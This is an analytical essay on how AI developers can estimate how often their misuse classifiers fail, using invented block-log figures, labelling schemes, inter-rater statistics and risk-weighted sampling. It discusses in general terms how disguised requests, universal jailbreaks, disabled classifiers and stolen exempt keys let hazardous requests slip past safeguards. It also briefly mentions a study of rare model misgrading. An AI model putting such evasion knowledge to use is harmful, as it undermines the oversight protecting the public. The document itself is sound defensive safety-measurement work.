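The naive figure is too low for two reasons. Undiscovered misses make its numerator too small, and false positives make its denominator too large. If misses are few compared with correct blocks, the naive figure is close to dM / B and the true one is close to M / πB. Dividing one by the other gives:

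naive figure ÷ true figure ≈ d × π

In the invented month π is 16%, so if d is 10%, the naive figure is about 1.6% of the true one. The table gives both figures, along with the results of other ways of counting.

| What the analyst counts (invented month) | Failures | Demands | Failure probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All blocks and the 5 misses somebody found | 5 | 5,955 | 0.08% |
| Correct blocks and the 5 misses somebody found | 5 | 955 | 0.5% |
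| All blocks and all 50 misses | 50 | 6,000 | 0.83% |
| All hazardous requests | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Malicious requests only | 40 | 400 | 10% |
| Malicious actors | 8 | 20 | 40% |

The highest figure is almost 500 times the lowest, though all six describe the same safeguard in the same month. The 5%, 10% and 40% figures are each correct for a particular definition of a demand or unit of counting, and the other three are wrong. To get from 0.08% to 5%, the developer needs to both remove the false positives and find every miss. Removing the false positives without looking for more misses raises the estimate to only 0.5%, and finding every miss without removing the false positives raises it to 0.83%.

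The naive failure probability also improves when a developer wrongly blocks more harmless requests. Suppose the false positive rate in the invented month rose tenfold, to 0.5%, while recall stayed at 95%. The log would grow to 50,945 blocks. Assuming every miss is known, the naive figure would fall from 0.83% to 0.1%, although the same 50 hazardous requests would get through. If the developer instead cut the false positive rate to a tenth of its original level, the naive figure would rise to 3.3%, and an improvement for users would look like a fourfold loss of reliability.

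### Why the errors cancel, and when they stop cancelling

If the developer knows about all 50 misses, multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability gives the right number of failures even when it has counted every block as a demand:

6,000 × 0.83% = 50 misses

1,000 × 5% = 50 misses

The number of demands appears twice in the calculation, once as the demand rate and once in the denominator of the failure probability, so it cancels out. With M known misses and B blocks, (M + B) × M / (M + B) = M. The analyst would get 50 for any value of B, and would get 5 if the developer had found only 5 misses. The result is just the number of known misses, which the analyst needed to start the calculation.

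A failure probability is useful when someone applies it where nobody has counted the misses, such as next year's traffic or a new product with the same safeguard. In those cases, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose outside experts estimate that a new service will receive 1,000 hazardous requests a month. At a failure probability of 0.83%, about 8 would get through, but if the safeguard performs as it did in the invented month, 50 will. A developer that had found only 5 of its misses would use 0.08% and predict less than one.

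Conversely, multiplying a correct failure probability by an inflated count of demands gives too many failures. If testers had correctly measured the probability at 5% and an analyst multiplied it by 6,000 supposed demands, the result would be 300 misses.

Some published risk models take the number of attempts and the chance of success from different sources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes danger thresholds that could apply to every AI company. For each type of cyberattack, it multiplies the number of independent attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. Because the sources differ, a mistake in the number of attempts does not produce a matching mistake in the chance of success, or the reverse.

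Their model also includes an "exposure" factor for the conditions under which a company releases its AI. Public access through a programming interface has an exposure of 1, and tighter controls lower it. Under their central assumptions, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, and to about 0.74% to keep it below $500 million. If, as a simplification, a company offered its safeguard's failure probability as proof of its exposure, the naive 0.83% would meet the $1 billion target, while the true 5% would be more than three times too high. If the company found only 5 misses, it would report 0.08% and appear to meet both targets.

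Anterola and colleagues chose the model's values themselves and call the two percentages illustrative. Exposure also depends on factors like stolen accounts and identity checks, which a classifier's failure probability doesn't cover. The researchers say verifying a company's claims would require audited data on how often people get around monitoring and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. An auditor who accepted "misses divided by misses plus blocks" as such data would pass companies that should fail.

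Even the correct 5% is an average, and very different risks can produce it. A safeguard that receives 1,000 hazardous requests a month might miss about 50 of them every month, or it might miss none for 19 months and then all 1,000 in the twentieth, after somebody published a jailbreak that worked on everything. Both patterns average 5%. A developer that measured the safeguard during the 19 quiet months would find no misses even if it read every conversation.

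### Is it cautious to count every block?

A developer that cannot tell which blocked requests were dangerous might treat them all as dangerous. This is prudent when only the demand rate matters. Counting 6,000 demands instead of 1,000 overstates the danger sixfold, so a developer that used the figure to set its safeguards budget would probably spend too much rather than too little.

Counting every block as a dangerous request makes the failure probability too low, because each false positive is recorded as a dangerous request that the safeguard stopped, and 5,000 false positives add 5,000 successes. Multiplying the failure probability by the exaggerated demand rate doesn't correct the error, because the false positives cancel out and leave only the number of misses somebody found. The resulting risk estimate is correct if every miss was found and too low otherwise.

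The overstated demand rate makes the final estimate cautious only if the failure probability isn't computed from blocks, as in the example that predicted 300 misses instead of 50. Excess caution also has drawbacks. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build their risk estimate on assumptions that lean towards overstating danger, but they warn that overdoing this risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

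A wide safety margin, such as the one Anthropic gave Fable 5, makes the distortion worse because it adds false positives. In the wide-margin version of the invented month, the safeguard missed 10 hazardous requests instead of 50 and made 50,985 blocks. The true failure probability fell from 5% to 1%, a fivefold improvement. With every miss known, the naive probability would fall from 0.83% to 0.02%, and the developer could claim that the margin had made the safeguard more than forty times as reliable.

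False positives also strengthen claims based on a clean record. If a safeguard meets n independent demands without a failure, its failure probability is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because at a failure probability of 3/n, n successes in a row would occur only about 5% of the time. Suppose that nobody had found any misses in the invented month. Counting all 5,950 blocks as demands would give an upper limit of 0.05%, while counting only the 950 correct blocks would give 0.3%. The 5,000 false positives make the limit about six times lower, although none of them tested whether the safeguard could stop a hazardous request. Both limits are far below the true 5% because the rule requires that no failures happened, and here failures had happened but nobody had noticed them.

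A record with no failures is more informative when the denominator is a count of real attempts to break the safeguard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to find a universal jailbreak by random search. Where the search found none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. Harmless traffic is not part of the search, so it cannot inflate that bound. The bound applies only to random search, and a more inventive attacker might find a jailbreak for less.

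### Why the misses differ from the blocks

The hazardous requests a developer catches are a biased sample of all hazardous requests, because a classifier is more likely to miss disguised questions than plain ones. Studying the caught requests is therefore not a reliable way to make up for the missing data.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 hazardous requests in the invented month were plain and 100 were disguised, and the safeguard missed 10 of the plain requests and 40 of the disguised ones.

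| Invented split | Requests | Blocked | Missed | Failure probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 900 | 890 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Disguised | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| All hazardous requests | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |

Disguised requests make up 10% of the hazardous requests, 6% of the correct blocks and 80% of the misses. An expert who read all 950 correct blocks would think disguises were a minor problem. If attackers learned from one another and half of the next month's 1,000 hazardous requests were disguised, the safeguard would miss about 206 of the 1,000, and the failure probability would rise to about 21%.

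The bias also makes the requests that an old classifier correctly blocked a poor test set for a new one. The old classifier scores 100% on that set by construction, so the new one can only match it or look worse, even if it would have caught most of the 50 requests that the old one missed. Training a new classifier mainly on old blocks has a related drawback, because the examples teach it to recognize what the old one already recognized.

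Skilled attackers have the most reason to send requests that look ordinary. Anthropic says sophisticated actors know how to disguise dangerous biological tasks as normal research. A serious campaign can trigger few blocks, since some of the hackers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used AI at every stage of their operations before the company stopped them.

### Misses that nobody finds

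A hazardous request can be missing from a count of blocks not only because it was disguised but also because the safeguard was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a case, which Anthropic itself disclosed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic worries about.

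We cannot tell from these numbers how many of the exchanges were hazardous, if any. But a failure probability computed from the block log would not have reflected the episode at all, because a classifier that is switched off blocks nothing and records no errors. If the classifiers had refused 0.05% of the exchanges, the rate Cunningham and colleagues found on ordinary traffic, they would have blocked about 66,500 in those eleven months. A developer that counted classifier blocks separately for each platform might have noticed the problem from a zero where it expected thousands, while a company-wide total would have hidden it.

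Anthropic also switches the classifiers off for some vetted users. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 such exemptions. Answering these users is not a failure, because Anthropic has decided to allow their requests. But if a criminal stole an exempt user's login key, hazardous requests sent with it would get answers without any classifier blocks. Anthropic pays outside firms to search the internet, including criminal markets, for leaked keys from exempt organizations.

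Developers can look for misses by running a slower, more powerful classifier on conversations that have already ended. Anthropic's safeguards plan of May 2025 included such "offline" classifiers to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. The company expected that they could outperform real-time classifiers because no user is waiting for an answer. It also thought they might help measure how often people discover jailbreaks. By February 2026 Anthropic had given this work less emphasis, saying that it had not been actionable enough to be a priority.

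It may be sensible not to assign staff to search answered requests for misses, because an engineer can fix a jailbreak that a tester reports without knowing how many other people used it. But someone estimating a failure probability needs that number, and without a search, d, the share of misses that have been found, is a guess. Suppose a developer knows of 5 misses and 950 correct blocks. If it has found every miss, the failure probability is 0.5%. If it has found one in ten, the probability is 5%, and if it has found one in a hundred, there were 500 misses and the probability is 34%. All three figures are consistent with the same log and the same list of known misses.

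A search also requires the developer to have kept the conversations. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* notes that in April 2026 the company completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A developer that quickly deletes the requests it answered protects its users' privacy, but it can then review only the old requests it blocked, not the hazardous ones it missed.

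### What published safety cases use instead

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. Neither its demand figure nor its measure of the safeguards' strength is a count of blocks.

Experts on the threat estimate the demand figure, which is the expected number of attempts a year. In an attempt, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. An attempt is therefore much closer to a campaign than to a request. If every month resembled the invented one and brought 20 new malicious actors, a year would produce 71,400 blocks and at most 240 attempts. The number of attempts would probably be much lower, because someone can send 20 requests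 in an afternoon and then lose interest.

Clymer and colleagues measure how long it takes to get past the safeguards, rather than a failure probability per request. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, a group paid to attack the system, then tries to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many answers each member gets and how many hours that takes. Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account.

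The next step converts time into risk. Suppose a novice needs r answers and could obtain Q answers a week without safeguards. The work would take r/Q weeks. If getting past the safeguards adds E(r) weeks, the novice reaches the same point later:

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q weeks

Safeguards reduce risk by making people give up. Suppose a novice needs 50 answers and gets 5 a week, so the work takes 10 weeks, and safeguards add another 15. Experts expect 100 people to try each year, and think 40 of them would continue for 10 weeks but only 5 for 25 weeks. If everyone who continues long enough has a 10% chance of causing the harm, the safeguards cut the expected number of successes from 4 a year to 0.5. The full model lets the chance of success rise gradually with time, multiplies the expected number of successes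 by the damage from each, and subtracts the harm that would have happened without any AI assistant.

The classifiers log each block, and an account with repeated suspicious requests faces suspension and then a ban. The log helps the developer decide whom to ban. The risk estimate includes the time an attacker loses to bans, but not the number of blocks.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that attempts are independent, but a published jailbreak would help everyone at once. They therefore simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk passed the acceptable limit three months later, leaving time for a developer that can respond within one month. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the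 researchers worked, says a developer could track such changes after release by testing continuously or paying rewards for jailbreaks.

In its February report, Anthropic rates the risk that its models contribute to catastrophe through known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it is most concerned about jailbreaks that work on nearly every question in the subject without making the answers worse. By that standard, the 50 misses in the invented month might include no serious failure, or one actor with a reliable method might account for most of the danger. Anthropic says it is unsure whether a short exchange could be enough, for example if someone got a detailed plan in one session and carried it out alone.

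Much of the evidence comes from a bounty programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Testers try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an average of more than 100 have been active each month since May 2025. The programme avoids the main faults of a block log, since every tester is trying to get through and the company checks whether each answer is informative. The result still depends on whether failures are measured per query or per hour of testing. Cunningham and colleagues found almost the same rate of serious vulnerabilities in two of their experimental systems, about 0.009 per thousand queries, but testers needed less time on average to find one in the system that was cheaper to run.

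Testers can also miss jailbreaks that others find. In the bounty programme, nobody found a jailbreak that made the cheaper system answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A developer that relied on the bounty results alone would have recorded no failures of that kind.

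## What would have to be labelled, and who can do it?

Someone has to label the 5,950 entries in the invented log with facts that the system did not record before anyone can use them to count demands or failures. Nuclear operators do something similar when they report whether an actuation was valid. An AI developer needs more than one such label, because people can misread a block in several ways.

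| Field | What the labeller enters | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous by content | Yes or no, and which version of the policy applied | Counting false positives as demands |
| Severity | How much the answer would have helped someone cause harm | Treating a trivial request like a grave one |
| Likely purpose | Harmful, not harmful or unknown, with the evidence | Counting curious users as attackers |
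| Known test | Yes or no | Counting the developer's own tests as outside demand |
| Actor and campaign | A code for each, and how certain the link is | Counting 20 tries by one person as 20 people |
| Source of the trigger | Typed text, file, search result, memory or automatic resend | Blaming users for text they did not write |
| Classifier version and threshold | The settings in force at the time | Mistaking a new setting for a change in users |
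| Outcome after the block | Gave up, got a fallback answer, or tried again and failed or succeeded | Counting a delayed success as a prevented one |

Software can record the classifier version and threshold when a request is blocked, and it can identify test requests if the developer registers its test accounts beforehand. Most of the other fields require judgement, so the record should also name the labeller.

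Harmful content and harmful purpose need separate fields because either can occur without the other. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), a paper from the technology company Cisco, gives two examples involving harassment. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the model refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread may receive harassing material without wanting any.

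The outcome needs its own field because a forbidden request often gets a safe answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), 53% of 6,000 test prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 (8.5%) made at least one of seven models fail. The possible outcomes also depend on the type of block. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic hands some cyber and biology requests to a less capable model but outright blocks attempts to extract Opus 5.5's reasoning.

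### Three invented blocks

The table below shows the completed record for three blocked requests from the invented month. An office worker asked for a summary of a shared folder, a paid tester asked for a missing step in making a nerve agent, and an unidentified user asked how to grow a dangerous bacterium, supposedly for a vaccine.

| Field | Office worker | Paid tester | Unidentified user |
|---|---|---|---|
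| Hazardous by content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | None | High | High |
| Likely purpose | Not harmful | Not harmful | Unknown |
| Known test | No | Yes | No |
| Actor and campaign | One employee, no campaign | One tester, no campaign | Two accounts, probably one person, one campaign |
| Source of the trigger | Old toxicology report in the folder | Typed text | Typed text |
| Classifier version and threshold | Version 3, 0.5 | Version 3, 0.5 | Version 3, 0.5 |
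| Outcome after the block | Less capable model wrote the summary | Rephrased, blocked again | Rephrased, got an answer on the twelfth try |

Two of the three blocks in the log are demands by content, and only one of those came from outside the developer's testing programme. If demands are defined by purpose, the count is zero or one, depending on what the unidentified user wanted. The last field shows that the third block only delayed an answer, so an analyst should not record it as a harm averted.

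Without the "unknown" option, the reviewer would have to guess the third user's purpose, and the guess would look as reliable as the entry for the registered tester. If an investigation later shows that the vaccine story was false, the developer should add a new, dated label and keep the old one, so that the counts it has already published can still be reproduced.

### Who can judge what a request asks for?

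Domain experts are the best judges of a request's content and severity. A virologist, for example, can tell whether a question about growing a virus concerns a school experiment or a difficult step in making a weapon. But experts are scarce, each knows a narrow field, and they can't tell from the text who is asking.

Language models can read far more, but they may judge technical material by its vocabulary. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific misuse, argues that automated judges lack expertise in specialized subjects and rely on superficial cues. Its creators had a reason to stress this problem, since they present their own scoring method as the remedy. But the concern is plausible for a block log, because a model that reacts to the word "toxin" would confirm many of the classifier's mistakes.

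To see how reliable labels are, researchers measure how often labellers agree. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labelled the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and answers. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 78% of the pairs, because both called most pairs safe. They must have disagreed on at least 58 pairs, the difference between 161 and 103, so their agreement was at most about 94% and their κ at most about 0.75.

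A developer that hired only the second person would have counted 36% fewer harmful pairs than one that hired only the first. The researchers used a language model to label all 42,000 of their pairs. Of the 1,050 pairs that both people also labelled, the model marked 163 as harmful. Its labels matched the first person's more closely than the two people's labels matched each other, so they reflect the first person's standard of harm more than the second's.

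Agreement depends heavily on how difficult the cases are. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of answers from four models. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like κ for larger groups, was 0.80 overall but ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 depending on which model had written the answers. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues deliberately chose difficult prompts, which a classifier had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. On the prompts that more than one person labelled, κ was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful. The new labels matched those in the original dataset for only 72% of prompts.

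The figure of 0.55 may be the better guide to real block logs, particularly if the developer uses a wide safety margin, because such logs contain many borderline requests. Reviewers can agree on most of these only if the policy settles the difficult cases in advance. Berlin and Swanda tested this with language models as labellers. Given one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. With much longer rulebooks (the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long), the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000.

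### How Pinterest checks its model labels

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has used language models to label content every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Subject-matter experts label a "gold set" of correct answers, and engineers then test a model and its instructions against it. They also compare the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers, and publish the measurement only if the differences fall within limits set for each policy.

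After launch, human reviewers continue the checks by labelling a random part of each day's sample. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two further tests. The first runs the model on newly added gold items to see whether it can handle new kinds of content. The second reruns the same model on an old, unchanged gold set. If the results differ, something in the software has broken, since nothing else should have changed.

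A majority vote of three people is a better standard than one reviewer. Dobi and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number, for two policy areas. The majority of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above a single reviewer, and the majority of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below one. The models were therefore nearly as good as one trained reviewer, but outsiders can't tell how good that reviewer was because the absolute scores are confidential.

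Individual models differed much more. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below the single reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it. If a developer switched its labeller from one to the other, the number of hazardous requests it found could jump even though users were asking for the same things. The label record therefore needs to include the labelling model's version as well as the classifier's.

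An AI developer could copy most of this system, but a majority vote of three ordinary reviewers would be less useful for a question about virology than for adult content, the example Tian and colleagues use. Three people who don't understand a laboratory method can easily agree on the wrong answer. Tian and colleagues treat high agreement with low accuracy as a sign that labellers share a misunderstanding, which only an expert gold set can reveal. When a policy changes, Pinterest's experts relabel the gold set under the new rules to see which labels change. Anthropic could have done the same when it began to allow requests to find software vulnerabilities.

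### Why more reviewers cannot settle a user's purpose

Two experts who disagree about what a request asks for can usually settle it by rereading the request and consulting the policy. This often doesn't work for the sender's purpose, because the deciding evidence isn't in the text. When a China-linked hacker falsely told Gemini that he was competing in a hacking contest, three reviewers who saw only that prompt might all have judged it harmless practice. A vote among reviewers can correct one person's careless reading, but not a mistake they all make because the prompt misled them.

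Studies of "intent" mostly measure whether labellers agree about what a text suggests. Berlin and Swanda had people and language models label whether each of 392 test conversations contained an attempt to cause or obtain harm. For non-violent crime, three people with the full rulebook disagreed on 30% of the conversations, while three language models disagreed on 8%. The gap was much smaller for harassment (4.3% against 3.8%) and hate speech (2.3% against 1.4%). Some of the people's errors came from filing conversations under a neighbouring category, which the models avoid because they label each category separately. But the models' agreement shows only that they apply the rulebook consistently, since nobody knew what a real user had wanted.

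Annotators can agree much less when the intent label is more detailed. In *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators reached a κ of 0.74 to 0.82 on whether a model had explicitly refused, but only 0.08 to 0.25 on a score that described intent in five fields. The second task was more complicated, which probably explains part of the gap. Ferrao and colleagues had people describe each user's goal in a sentence. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, two people's sentences scored 0.62 on average, and a small language model's sentences scored 0.50 against the people's.

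These figures come from different tasks, so together they don't measure how much more reliable content labels are than purpose labels. Labelling purpose better would need evidence from outside the text, such as account investigations, verification or user complaints.

### What investigations and verification add

Investigators can compare an account's requests over months, link it to other accounts and look for related activity outside the chatbot. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes accounts that OpenAI banned for links to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations. Several of the users combined ChatGPT with other tools, including social media accounts, and posed as a dating agency, law firms or US officials. Someone reviewing blocked requests who saw only one request for a polite letter from a law firm would have had little reason to suspect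 a scam.

Investigations are therefore the best source for the purpose, actor and campaign fields. But companies investigate accounts that already look suspicious, so the results don't represent all users. If investigators found that 80% of the accounts they examined were malicious, they couldn't assume the same rate among the rest.

Passing the check for a verified-access programme is good evidence that a user has a legitimate job, but a professional penetration tester can still attack a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI still requires verified users to follow its usage policies. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* limits each approval to particular people or services, projects, models and products. It also advises customers whose software can take sensitive security actions to check every proposed action against the approved scope, which would be unnecessary if knowing who users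 are were enough to know their purpose.

Verification also misses many harmless users. Anthropic's programme for life sciences and OpenAI's route for biologists are for people at approved organizations, so a curious student or an independent researcher remains "unknown". An analyst who treated unverified users as suspicious would mostly measure who works for an institution. Verified users are more useful for finding false positives. Opus 5.5 is not yet part of Anthropic's cyber verification programme, so security firms the company has already checked can still trigger the cyber classifiers. Those firms' blocked requests would be a good place to look for legitimate work.

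### What appeals and ban figures label

Users can report blocks they think were mistakes. OpenAI asks people whose harmless requests are repeatedly blocked to send the time, the model and the request ID, which would let a reviewer find the matching log entry. But only some users complain, and a researcher who needs an answer for work may be more likely to do so than a student with an idle question. Malicious users can also complain, and may claim to be researchers. OpenAI says that seeing its safety notice doesn't mean it has found a violation, so the notice can't serve as a label either.

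Both kinds of error appear in decisions about whole accounts. The Argentine financial company Belo lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Anthropic told Belo that its team had reviewed the automated signals before the ban. Anthropic later restored access, and Belo's technology chief called the ban an apparent false positive. Human review evidently did not prevent the mistake. Because one dispute affected dozens of accounts, the number of appeals can differ greatly from the number of wrongly banned accounts.

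Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. If each appeal concerned one account banned in the same period, users appealed about 3.5% of bans and won about 11% of those appeals. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans, which probably underestimates the share of mistakes because many wrongly banned people may not have appealed. Applying the 11% to every ban would give 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably too high because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The published figures are not enough to narrow the range between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

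The number of bans is an even worse guide to dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 for the following six months. Anthropic counted 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, before the total rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026. The company bans accounts for repeatedly violating its usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service, and it doesn't publish a breakdown by reason. A surge of sign-ups from unsupported countries could have caused the rise without any requests about weapons.

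OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists the number of child-safety reports for the first half of 2026 (126,597) and several counts of government requests, but no overall total of bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes moderation figures for the European Union, but these can't be read as a count of dangerous users. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that removing one item and closing its owner's account count as separate actions, and that warnings are listed under suspensions. Outside complaints are counted under the category the complainant chose, even when OpenAI found a different violation or none.

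### A range for malicious demand

Since many senders' purposes will remain unknown, a developer should publish a range for malicious demand. Suppose experts correctly identify the 950 hazardous requests among the blocks in the invented month. The test register and verification then show that 360 of these had no harmful purpose, investigators establish that 90 were malicious, and 500 remain unknown. The number of blocked malicious requests is between 90, if none of the unknown ones were malicious, and 590, if all of them were. This range includes the true number of malicious requests, which is also 360 in this example.

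Discarding the unknown cases, as some analysts would, underestimates the number of malicious requests. Testers are easy to identify from a register, while malicious users try to hide, so the unknown group contains a larger share of malicious users. Of the other 450 cases, 20% were malicious, and applying that share to all 950 gives 190 malicious requests, about half the true number. The range from 90 to 590 avoids this error as long as the definite labels are right, but it covers only blocked requests. The misses would have to be labelled separately.

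A range this wide would be of little help in budgeting for four investigators or five, and it may be too wide for comparing two years, but it does rule out the claim that all 950 hazardous requests came from attackers. Investigating more of the unknown cases would narrow the range, but asking more reviewers to guess from the same text would not.

### Privacy, missing text, dangerous material and cost

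Pinterest's labellers see content and its description but not users' identities, and their labels don't lead to action against anyone. A block record can't be as impersonal, because its actor field is there to link requests from the same person. A developer could replace names with codes and keep the measurement staff separate from the staff who ban accounts. It could also delete the conversation after labelling, but then nobody could relabel the request if the policy changed.

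Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer keeps none of their conversations. OpenAI checks these customers' requests individually as they arrive, but reviewers can't read them later. Suppose a fifth of the blocks in the invented month, 1,190, came from such customers, and reviewers found 760 hazardous requests among the other 4,760. The total number of correct blocks could then be anything from 760 to 1,950. If we assume the missing blocks resemble the rest, we get 950, which is right only if these customers ask the same kinds of questions as everyone else. An automatic labeller could record a few fields before the text is deleted, but no expert could check them afterwards.

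For business customers, the actor field depends on whether the company sends OpenAI a separate safety identifier for each of its users. If it doesn't, OpenAI may restrict the whole organization.

Labelling can be dangerous. Someone who reviews blocks mostly reads questions, but someone who reviews misses also reads the answers, which may contain working instructions for a weapon. Each additional reviewer could leak or misuse those instructions, so a developer would want few reviewers for the most serious cases, although a majority vote needs at least three. Reviewers can also find violent or abusive material distressing. Partly for this reason, Pinterest uses models for most of its labelling and has trained staff do the checks, with support.

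At five minutes each, one reviewer would need about 500 hours to label the 5,950 blocks in the invented month. Having three reviewers vote on each block would take 1,500 hours. Reading all ten million requests would take one person more than 800,000 hours. Pinterest's system labels over a million items a day, at about 95% less per label than human review costs. A similar system might read the invented month's traffic in ten days. But if it wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms among the answered requests, though only 50 of those requests were hazardous. An expert would need about 800 more hours to check those alarms.

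## How do labels turn a block log into usable estimates?

A developer can estimate how many of the 5,950 blocks were correct by labeling a random sample. If experts label 600 blocks chosen at random from the invented month, they will find about 96 hazardous requests, or 16%. For a share x measured on n random items, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(x × (1 − x) / n), which is about 3 percentage points here. The estimate for the whole log is therefore about 950 hazardous requests, give or take 175. At five minutes per block, labeling the sample takes 50 hours, while labeling the whole log would take about 500.

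The team has to choose the blocks at random, though. A safety team would naturally read the highest-scoring blocks first. If 400 of the 600 highest-scoring blocks were hazardous and an analyst applied that share to the whole log, the estimate would be almost 4,000 hazardous blocks.

### Why a plain random sample finds almost no misses

Random sampling works much less well on the requests that the safeguard allowed. The invented month has 9,994,050 of them, and only 50 are misses, or about one in 200,000. A random sample of 20,000 would contain 0.1 misses on average. About nine times in ten it would contain none, and the developer would estimate zero misses. Otherwise it would usually contain one, and the developer would estimate 500, which is ten times too high. The estimates would average 50 over many samples, but no single estimate would be close to 50.

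Finding no misses in 20,000 requests is also compatible with a miss rate of up to 3 in 20,000, which would mean 1,500 misses. With 950 correct blocks, the failure probability could be anything from zero to 61%. The developer would have to label two million requests to find ten misses on average.

Researchers who measure rare model behaviour have the same difficulty. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. That result rules out only rates above about 0.1%. In the paper's main example, a small model trained to write a secure piece of code typically made no mistake in 2,000 runs, and measuring the failure rates before and after training took a few hundred thousand runs.

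The method makes the failure more common. It moves the model back along the direction of its safety training, past where that training began, until mistakes are frequent enough to count, and then extrapolates to the real model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. A developer could use this method to study its own model, but it can't make its users ask for dangerous things more often, so to count misses in real traffic, the developer has to look where they are likely to be.

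### Sampling by risk score

Pinterest's safety models already give each item of content a risk score. Dobi and colleagues do not treat those scores as labels, but use them to decide which items to label. Each item gets a weight:

weight = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of views, s is the risk score, and ε is a small positive number that allows even an item with a score near zero to be selected. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the choice, and Pinterest sets both to 1. An item's chance of selection on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The result is a probability sample because every item had a known, non-zero chance of selection.

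Risky items are overrepresented in this sample, so a direct count would exaggerate the problem. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator corrects for this by dividing each item by its chance of selection. An AI developer would count each request once instead of by views, so C is 1 and the formula for m draws becomes:

estimated misses = (1 / m) × the sum of 1/p over all misses found

On each draw, a miss has probability p of being selected and adds 1/p to the sum if it is. Its average contribution per draw is therefore p × 1/p = 1, whatever its risk score. Poor risk scores make the estimate less precise, but they don't make it systematically too high or too low.

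Dobi and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation by making the scores less and less informative. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. On the live service, sampling by risk as well as views raised the share of violations among the labelled items by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy.

Reweighting can change the estimate substantially. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) examined machine translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, using a sample that overrepresented high-risk items. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 sampled items. Weighting each risk group by its actual size gave an estimate of 2.9% for all 46,479 items.

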